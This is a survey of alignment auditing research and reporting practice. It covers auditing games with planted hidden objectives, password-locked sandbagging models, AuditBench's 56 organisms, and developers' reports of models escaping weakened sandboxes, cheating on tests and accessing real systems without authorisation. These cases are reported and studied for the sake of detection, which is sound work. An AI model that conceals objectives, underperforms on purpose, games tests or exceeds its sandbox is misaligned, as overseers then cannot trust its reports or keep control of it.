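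Experiments on the released Llama models in August 2026 raised the possibility that the adapter mainly changes the role the model plays. Steering the models with a vector for the role of a spy, with no adapter attached, revealed planted behaviours about as often as the adapter did. The vector came from ordinary role-play prompts unrelated to self-description, and the experimenters had expected it to make the models more secretive. In one success, a model trained to structure every explanation as a round trip described its own replies as a journey that comes full circle. It may have been reporting the habit or only showing it. The experiments also showed that the reports can easily go wrong. A misleading opening to the answer nearly eliminated correct reports from a model with the adapter attached. With the adapter, the original Llama made a false claim even after a neutral opening, although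 it did this without the adapter too.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for strong introspection. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on something that can't be worked out from the input. The second is that the model must represent facts about its own internal states, not just use those states. They found that earlier experiments did not meet these conditions. In one kind, a simple classifier given only the input predicted the models' internal states as well as the models did. In another, models that were supposed to detect tampering with their activations often reported tampering when the researchers had only changed the prompt.

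Trained adapters do better on the first condition. A general question about unusual behaviour contains no clue about a particular model's preference for the NBA, so a correct answer has to come from the weights. Yoshida and colleagues tested this more directly by swapping activations between a model that had become safer and one that had become riskier. With the delta-aware adapter, swapping only the part of the activations that fine-tuning had added moved the model's judgment towards the other model's. With an ordinary adapter, the effect was smaller and sometimes in the wrong direction. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls this kind of causal dependence "grounding" and treats it as one of several requirements for an introspective report.

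It is unclear whether the second condition is met. If a model names its hidden topic by activating a version of the behaviour, as Goel and colleagues suggest, it doesn't need to represent itself as a model with that behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, though this ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks.

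An auditor can use an accurate report whether or not it counts as introspection, but a model that reports nothing is harder to interpret. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that faithful self-reports lag far behind a model's performance during training and then appear abruptly, so a model may have learned a behaviour well before it can describe it. Anyone who controls a model's weights can also defeat the method.

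## How the methods compare on models with planted behaviours

Most experiments described so far tested one kind of method, often on models that suited it. Auditing games allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can give investigators different tools and count how often they find the planted behaviour. The first investigators were teams of people, but language-model agents now do much of this work because they can repeat the same audit hundreds of times without remembering the answer.

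### Four teams and the reward-model sycophant

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes the first large game of this kind, in which the model under audit was the reward-model sycophant. A red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit 47 of the 52 biases. The model also exploited the other five, as the later replication did, and new ones that the researchers introduced only at test time. At first it readily admitted that it was aiming for a high score. The red team then trained it to hide its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

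Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model. After some open-ended work, they were given one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams succeeded after finding the small part of the training data that describes the biases, which let them read the full list there or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

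This suggests that access to the data was decisive, but there were only four teams. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. The teams also had different levels of access to the model. And as Anthropic points out, a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything wrong with the model.

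The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder and needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the active latents, and found one that activates on training documents about reward-model biases. Anthropic later found the documents just as well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. The autoencoder result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the method can extract knowledge a model is hiding.

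The autoencoder did have an advantage when the starting point was an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. Searching the data for similar text turned up only more recipes, but the latents active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model biases. Switching these latents on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

### Agents in place of teams

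For *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers at Anthropic gave the same game to an investigator agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many investigations in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The pooling matters because extra runs alone don't give an answer. If ten independent runs each succeed 13% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is

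$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 75\%$$

but an auditor would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data mattered most for winning the game. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Two other agents had different tasks. One builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. This task is much easier than the investigator's because the agent is told what to look for. The other agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, looking for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person has to review the many potentially concerning transcripts it produces.

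### Models that hide their abilities

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four investigators five models and asked which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A red team had trained two of the models, both based on Llama 3.3 70B, to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a "password". To mislead the investigators, the red team had also given odd habits to one of these two models and to two of the three benign ones.

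In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
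| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, whereas tossing a coin would get two or three right. The team's percentages are not very reliable. To win, it had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, and Taylor and colleagues think this led it to exaggerate its estimates.

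Cedar appeared benign because it had learned to match the weaker model's next-token probabilities, so it made the mistakes a weak model would make. In its first report, the team called Cedar the only model that should be deployed. Prompts meant to draw out hidden ability were also misleading, because they often raised the benign models' scores by at least as much. Yew was a copy of the team's trusted reference model, but the team found its repeated failed commands suspicious because they expected a more capable model.

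Probes for deception did better. They gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. The team didn't trust the probes enough, and relying on them would have improved its answers.

The rules excluded the comparison that would probably have helped most. The team wasn't allowed to work out which models the suspects came from, because it could then have compared their scores with the originals'. A developer checking the effects of its own post-training can make this comparison, and a drop as broad as Cedar's would stand out. (It would not help if the base model were already sandbagging.)

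In the second phase, the team fine-tuned suspect models on a single correct solution to a benchmark question, hoping that one example would unlock a hidden ability without teaching a new one. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tasks where it had been hiding the most ability. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Since Oak had been hiding only about 13 points, much of this gain must have come from the training itself. Baobab, which wasn't hiding anything, also gained 10 points on a science benchmark.

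Training on one example reliably removed the sandbagging, but a rise in score wasn't reliable evidence that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training even if they haven't detected sandbagging. The example has to come from the task on which the model is sandbagging, because training on other tasks did not bring out Oak's hidden abilities. Models that sandbag because of a password may be easier to unlock than models that do so in pursuit of a goal.

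### Fifty-six models and one agent

AuditBench allows much larger comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version withholds information from users who might harm animals. Another hard-codes the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible, and presents this as a solution. Others favour Russia's geopolitical interests or try to make the user emotionally attached.

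The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

They also trained the target models not to confess. They had a language model play PRISM-4, pressed it until it confessed, and had another model rewrite those answers to remove the admissions. Half of the target models learned from the rewritten answers alone, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other half also learned from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, through Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gives 56 models.

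The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it has one other tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if a judge finds the planted behaviour among them. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
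|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Average over tools, easiest models (documents, SFT) | 51.3% |
| Average over tools, hardest models (conversations, KTO) | 22.2% |

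"Scaffolded" means a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs for the tool, runs them all on the target and returns the results. Without scaffolding, the three forms of output control added nothing to ordinary chat. The rates also rest on a lenient criterion, because an audit can succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten, and in practice someone would have to test them all.

Text completion's lead depends almost entirely on how the models were trained. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% of those with KTO. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of audits of conversation-trained models, which is below the overall rate for chat alone. The lead may not carry over to real models, which may not have learned their unwanted behaviours from documents.

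White-box tools also worked best on the easiest models. The five tools averaged 46.9% on those models, against 40.2% for chat alone. On the KTO models, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat. On the hardest quarter of the benchmark, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

Averages also hide cases in which one tool greatly improves the agent's success rate. One planted behaviour is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely discovers this by chatting with the model, because it has no reason to claim that it works at Anthropic. With scaffolded user-turn sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there, and the agent investigated further. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained SFT model and 14 of 16 audits of the conversation-trained one. No white-box tool helped with this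 behaviour.

Petri did worse than chat overall but better on some behaviours. When the models had been trained to defer to mistaken users, the agent identified the behaviour in 41 of 64 audits with Petri's results, compared with 17 with chat. When they had been trained to care about animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 audits with Petri and 60 with chat. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so it might have scored better with scenarios written for ordinary quirks.

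### Why useful evidence often doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by asking a judge that knew the planted behaviour whether the tool's output pointed to that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

First, agents don't use their tools enough. In two thirds of the audits where text completion was available without scaffolding, the agent never called it. With prefilling, it often chose openings that the audited model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

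Misleading results are another cause. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false admissions. On the easiest models, this steering lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the target only about a third as many messages of their own, and in half of these audits they used the messages to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

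Finally, an agent can have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. For the model that hard-codes test results, the sparse autoencoder returned a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A judge who knows the answer can see the connection, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the model was faking its solutions. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model becoming more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the agent interpreted this as sycophancy.

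A test in which the judge knows the answer therefore overstates how useful a tool will be in an audit. How much it overstates this also depends on the agent. The agent here, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might choose better openings and give up false leads sooner.

Evidence can also get lost when an agent summarises it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage. But its overall reports and average scores exposed only one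 of the three saboteurs, because sabotage by the other two was obscured by many milder problems that the benign models also had.

A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have succeeded alone if it had compared the models with the released Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves less in the game than the benign versions do. Averages are unreliable when the behaviour is rare and the baseline is noisy, so an auditor should also read the highest-scoring transcripts.

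### Where introspection adapters rank

Shenoy and colleagues report a success rate of 59% on AuditBench when the agent could use an introspection adapter, which makes a model describe its own trained behaviour, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The 59% and the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion probably come from different versions of the models, so the small gap may not mean that the two methods perform about equally well.

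In the first release in March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37% for chat alone and just over 50% for the best tools. They later found a fault in the training data for the KTO models, which make up half of the benchmark. In about 11% of the training pairs, the model learned to produce a user's message instead of an assistant's reply, so the affected models sometimes ended an answer by inventing the user's next message. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. Shenoy and colleagues published in April, and their 53% fits the March results, so they probably tested the adapter on the faulty models.

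Their own comparison of 59% with 53% is fairer, since both tools presumably faced the same models. It may still favour the adapter a little, because they chose its six categories of training data after seeing which combination worked best overall. Ranking the adapter against text completion would require running both on the corrected models, and even then a one-point difference would mean little. Each rate would have a standard error of about 1.6 points if all 896 audits were independent, and the real uncertainty is larger because the audits cover only 14 behaviours.

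The adapter also takes far more preparation than scaffolded text completion. But it produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, so part of the remaining problem is recognising the correct description among false ones.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

All these scores are for deliberately planted behaviours. AuditBench shows that the method of planting them can change the success rate by a factor of more than two. But its models may also differ in how strongly they show the behaviour, which would make some easier to audit than others.

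*The Model Organism Lottery* uses seven training methods to make small models believe false facts about cakes, prefer Italian food, or bring up submarines in military contexts. It adjusts each method until the models show the behaviour about equally often. White-box tools still work much better on some models than on others, and no training method consistently produces the easiest models to interpret across behaviours and tools.

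The most realistic of the seven methods repeats part of the original post-training. The researchers reran the preference-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, whose data is public, after altering some of the data to favour the new behaviour, for instance by rewriting existing examples for the Italian food model. This imitates what would have happened if the developer's data had contained the bias. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than those fine-tuned afterwards, and models that learned a behaviour by imitating another model's answers were harder still. The models tested have only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, but the results are good evidence that white-box tools look more effective on the usual models with planted behaviours than they would on more realistic ones.

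Careless training can also make an organism unrealistically hard to audit. *How to train your model organism* examines models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original developers had trained them to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and when an auditor asked one for an explanation, it gave none. Retraining 80 of these models with DPO restored much of their ordinary ability, and the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* suite, success with the logit lens correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general-knowledge test. A tool's low score may therefore partly reflect damage to the model, though the training methods differ in other ways too, so these results don't prove that the damage causes the tool to fail.

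One remedy is to average the weights of the organism and its base model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W^{\text{base}} + q\,W^{\text{tuned}}$$

A smaller $q$ makes the model more natural but weakens the behaviour, so the researcher looks for a value that keeps enough of both. Researchers can also check an organism for damage before using it. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for three of their corrected models, which kept 95.4% of the original's performance on instruction-following tests but still made up facts about themselves and sometimes went off topic.

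Auditing tools also find behaviours that nobody planted. The agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel found several in the Claude 4 models before release, including one that Anthropic named the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. These findings show that the agent works outside auditing games, but without a complete list of the behaviours it should have found, nobody can calculate how many it missed.

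## How findings are reported

An auditor who finds something in a real model has no known correct answer to check it against, so readers must judge the finding from the auditor's description. For commercial models, that description usually appears in a system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they use many tests to support a conclusion about how dangerous their models are. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, but they can check whether the evidence is strong enough to support the claim.

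### Four claims of increasing strength

A report can claim that a model showed a behaviour, that the model shows it more often than an earlier model did, that training caused the change, or that the behaviour serves an objective. Each claim needs evidence that the previous one doesn't.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The runs establish that the behaviour occurred, but the 21% rate (95% interval about 11% to 35%) is for one kind of task under those conditions.

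A tester has to run the same scenarios on another model to claim that the behaviour is more common than before. Järviniemi and colleagues did this in simulation. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

Claims about what caused a behaviour are harder to support. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. The cleanest way to show that training caused a behaviour is to train two copies of one checkpoint on data that differs only in the suspected cause, as Betley and colleagues did when they changed the prompts but kept the insecure code. Finding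 suspicious examples in the training data, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6's Russian answers, is good evidence, but weaker than the evidence from retraining without those examples.

An objective attributed to a model should also predict what the model does in situations that weren't used to propose that objective. The reward-model sycophant provides this kind of evidence because it exploited biases that were held out of its training. Nine runs of one hacking task can't provide it, even if the transcripts are alarming.

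### What a reader needs in order to check a claim

A report of findings first identifies the exact model tested. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) states that its observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and concern a snapshot it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. METR also discloses that it had API access and some information from Anthropic, worked without pay, and let Anthropic review and edit the text. Readers can therefore allow for later changes to the model and for the developer's influence on the wording.

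What a model's users see depends on its safeguards as well as its weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. A dangerous answer from Mythos is therefore evidence about the weights of both, but Fable's safeguards might prevent its users from receiving that answer.

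The reader also needs to know how the developer graded the answers. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The card had described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark, but the published scores came from runs that did not yet use it. Scores for another model graded as the card described would not have been comparable with the published ones.

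Search effort includes the ideas that failed. Suppose an auditor compares two identical models on 50 behaviours and counts any result with a 5% chance of arising by luck as a difference. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

A report of only the one "significant" difference would look convincing. The auditor can state how many behaviours they tested and correct for that number, or repeat the promising comparisons on new prompts. Repeating the comparisons is easy to explain to readers, and a false finding has only a 5% chance of passing again.

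### Checking the judge

Most reported rates are counts of an LLM judge's verdicts, so a report should show how well the judge agrees with people. Plain agreement is a poor measure when the behaviour is rare. If 3 of 100 transcripts show it, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human reader 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

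Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader flags a transcript. For the judge that never flags anything, both are 0.97, so kappa is zero.

It is more useful still to report the two kinds of error separately. If a judge catches a share $s$ of real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other transcripts, the true rate can be recovered from the judge's rate:

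$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{judge}} - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a judge flags 3% of transcripts and catches 80% of real cases. The true rate is about 2.5% if the judge's false-alarm rate is 1%, but about 0.6% if the false-alarm rate is 2.5%. People would have to label several hundred clean transcripts to tell these two false-alarm rates apart. The 40 labelled transcripts used to validate Bloom's judge are enough to choose between judges, but too few to support a claim about a 3% rate.

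Researchers should also test the judge on labelled examples from both models in a comparison. Post-training often changes a model's style, and if the judge is biased against the new style, its scores could show a change in behaviour where there is none.

A judge also scores the evidence from a model's internals. In the audit transcripts, it rated evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. On the scale, which cheema quotes, 1 means that the internal readouts showed no awareness, 2 to 5 covers both weak evidence and awareness unconnected to anything the model did, and 6 or more means that awareness of the test shaped a choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of its transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures don't show how often a model recognised a test without acting on it. Publishing the full distribution of scores would help, but the 2 to 5 band would still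 mix those cases with the ones where the evidence was weak.

The label also implies causation, because Anthropic defines the dimension as treating the situation as a test and letting that awareness "shape a substantive choice". A judge can infer this link from readouts, but confirming it requires an intervention, such as using steering to reduce the awareness and checking whether the choice changes.

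### The sandbox figures for Mythos 5.2

For the release of Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment for running code, and tested whether the model would still respect its limits. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

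A tester would need about 120,000 scenarios per model for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between Mythos 5.2's 3.1% and Opus 5.5's 3.3%. A few dozen would be enough to separate 3.1% from Mythos 5's 39%. The "less" in the article's title is therefore accurate as a comparison with Mythos 5, but the figures give no reason to think that Mythos 5.2 does better than Opus 5.5.

Neither comparison shows what caused the improvement. Opus 5.5 is a different model, and Mythos 5.1 came out between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, so the fall from 39% reflects at least two rounds of changes. Even a figure for Mythos 5.1 wouldn't show which part of training was responsible. The three percentages also aren't estimates of how often the models overstep in ordinary use, where the sandbox should be harder to leave and most tasks give them no reason to try.

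Anthropic adds an important caveat. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The size of this effect could matter a great deal. In peralice's experiment on Fable 5.2, the added line about a benchmark cut the cheating rate about fivefold. If suspicion had lowered the sandbox figure by the same factor, the rate without it would be about 15%. This would still be well below 39%, but nearly five times the rate for Opus 5.5. (The calculation is only an illustration, because the tasks were different and the model may have suspected a test even without the added line.)

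peralice also tested the models on honeypots, which are tasks built to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, but Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and is better mainly on honeypots it can recognise. It may recognise a weakened sandbox in the same way, which is another reason for caution.

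A reader could judge the sandbox result better with the number of scenarios, the rate for Mythos 5.1, and separate rates for transcripts with and without stated suspicion. Separate rates would not establish whether suspicion affects the behaviour, since some scenarios may both raise more suspicion and be more tempting. Running the same scenarios with the suspicion raised or lowered would be a much stronger test.

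### How developers argue from tests to risk

A risk report has to turn many such results into one judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, does this through numbered claims, each with a likelihood. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, meaning that Anthropic has probably not missed a serious problem that is present across situations. Four arguments support it:

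| Basis of the argument | Likelihood of the problem |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

None of the four arguments is enough alone to support "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them. That is reasonable if the arguments are unlikely to fail together. But if models behave well only when they recognise a test, that would weaken both the alignment assessment and, probably, much of the reassuring experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

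Laying out the argument this way lets a critic dispute one step instead of the overall impression. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, though Claude is not an independent reviewer.

Overall ratings are easier to misread. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its September system card for Fable 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change does not mean that newer models were measured to be more misaligned. The executive summary of the June card for Mythos 5 also initially listed the rating as "low" by mistake, while the body of the card listed it as "very low". A reader who missed the correction would have seen no change in August.

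Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains low. But for biology he wants to know what higher score would have changed the decision. This is a fair demand for any test of post-training, because almost any result can seem compatible with release if the developer hasn't said in advance which results would be worrying.

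Timing also limits what a report can cover. The August report's coverage ends on 15 July, and Mowshowitz considers that a long gap at the current pace of development (*Anthropic Risk Report*). The report also covers an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Outsiders depend almost entirely on what the developer reports about an unreleased model, whereas they can test a released one themselves, at least through its public interface.

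OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares deception rates in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, and reports a fall from 4.8% of answers for the earlier model o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. A rate from ordinary conversations is closer to what users meet than one from a weakened sandbox, but a monitor reading the model's written reasoning can miss deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, so it can report that a model has reached a threshold but not the level itself. This partly meets Mowshowitz's request, though it suits capabilities better than unexpected tendencies. Google also published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, about three weeks after the model's first release in March 2025.

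Differences like these make the documents hard to compare. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviews that card alongside four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. It examines the cards' transparency and verifiability, not the models themselves.

### Reporting standards and duties

*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting evaluations in model reports, developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model and any human baseline performed, and how the results informed their conclusions. The standard includes a three-page template and initially covers only benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities.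 Much of it would suit any behavioural test, but it was designed for fixed benchmarks, not for open-ended searches or evidence from activations or weights.

For uncertainty, the usual reference is Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), published by Anthropic. Miller recommends giving standard errors with every score, and calculating them by cluster when questions are related. The correction can be large. If a tester takes $m$ samples from each scenario, and $\rho$ is the correlation between samples from the same scenario, then $n$ samples are worth only about

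$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 samples from each of ten scenarios and a correlation of 0.3, a thousand samples are worth about 33.

Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. If the models' scores on the same questions have correlation $c$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2c\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

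A tuned model and its base often do poorly on the same questions, so $c$ is usually positive and the comparison becomes more precise with no extra work. This precision does not correct for a biased judge or a model that behaves differently when tested, so a narrow error bar can make a misleading number look more trustworthy.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily to show compliance with the AI Act, goes further. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a model report before putting such a model on the market. The report must cover how the developer ran and scored its evaluations, how results compare across model versions, and what access internal and external evaluators had. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant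 evaluation. Random sampling guards against selected transcripts, but if a behaviour occurs in 3% of runs, the chance that at least one of five samples shows it is only about 14%. The main omission is public access, since companies need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. The duties also concern systemic risks, so a strange but harmless habit from post-training may never appear in a report.

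In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before those standards exist. The deadlines don't determine whether an auditor can see weights, earlier checkpoints and training data, or whether it must publish its findings. These terms matter more than the hiring date for detecting what post-training changed.

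### Common faults

The most common overstatement is to report that something is absent when a search only failed to find it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were supposed to run without internet access. Anthropic first used an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which included a fourth incident.

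Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Recovering known cases is a useful check that should accompany every claim of absence, but four cases are a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$). The search would also miss any incident that showed none of the signs used in the initial scan, because Claude would never review it. Anthropic says that the scan found no other such cases, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

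Claims can also be broader than the tests behind them. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. It also limited some statements about future risk to failures like those it had already identified in the model. Most readers would have missed these changes without the changelog, which is a good reason for every developer to keep one.

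Labels that assert intent can turn evidence of a behaviour into a claim about an objective. The headline of Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* continues "and tries to hide it". The article reports, among other findings, that interpretability tools detected a suspicion of being tested in about 29% of Mythos Preview's transcripts, though the model's written reasoning didn't mention it. A model can leave a suspicion unwritten without hiding it, and showing concealment would require evidence that the omission depends on who might read the text. After publication, a reader's comment led peralice to withdraw a title that called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", although the measured change in cheating was the same under the new title.

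Striking transcripts show readers what a behaviour looks like, but readers can't infer how often it occurs from examples chosen for being striking. Examples can also come from the wrong model. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected an item that "actually came from Claude Opus 4.6". Publishing random transcripts next to the selected ones, and identifying the model and run for each, would address both problems.

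Unreported null results are the hardest fault for an outsider to detect. When a developer publishes three cases in which an interpretability tool explained a behaviour, the reader needs to know whether researchers tried it on four cases or 400. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast reports the success rates of tools that did worse than ordinary chat. These results show other auditors that more tools don't always help. Developers could do the same in system cards by listing every planned test, including those they abandoned or couldn't interpret.

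### Reasons to withhold details

Reports omit some details for good reasons. A full description of a biology test could help someone misuse the model, and details of a monitoring system could help an attacker avoid it. Transcripts may contain private information about users or victims of an incident. Published test scenarios can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise the test. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, especially about training data, but these deserve less weight when the withheld detail is the only way to check a safety claim.

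A developer can publish most of what a reader needs while revealing almost nothing that an attacker could use. This includes the number of runs, the confidence interval, the judge's error rates, the comparison model and the number of tests tried. If the developer removes sensitive details, it can state what it removed and why, and let an outside group examine the full version.

METR's work shows the value and limits of outside review. Its summary for Mythos 5.2 refers readers to a later assessment of Anthropic based on much more internal material. Because Anthropic could edit the summary, readers have to trust METR's statement that it approved the final version. But outside review can improve a company's own search even before the reviewer finds anything. While assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its first incident scan had missed.
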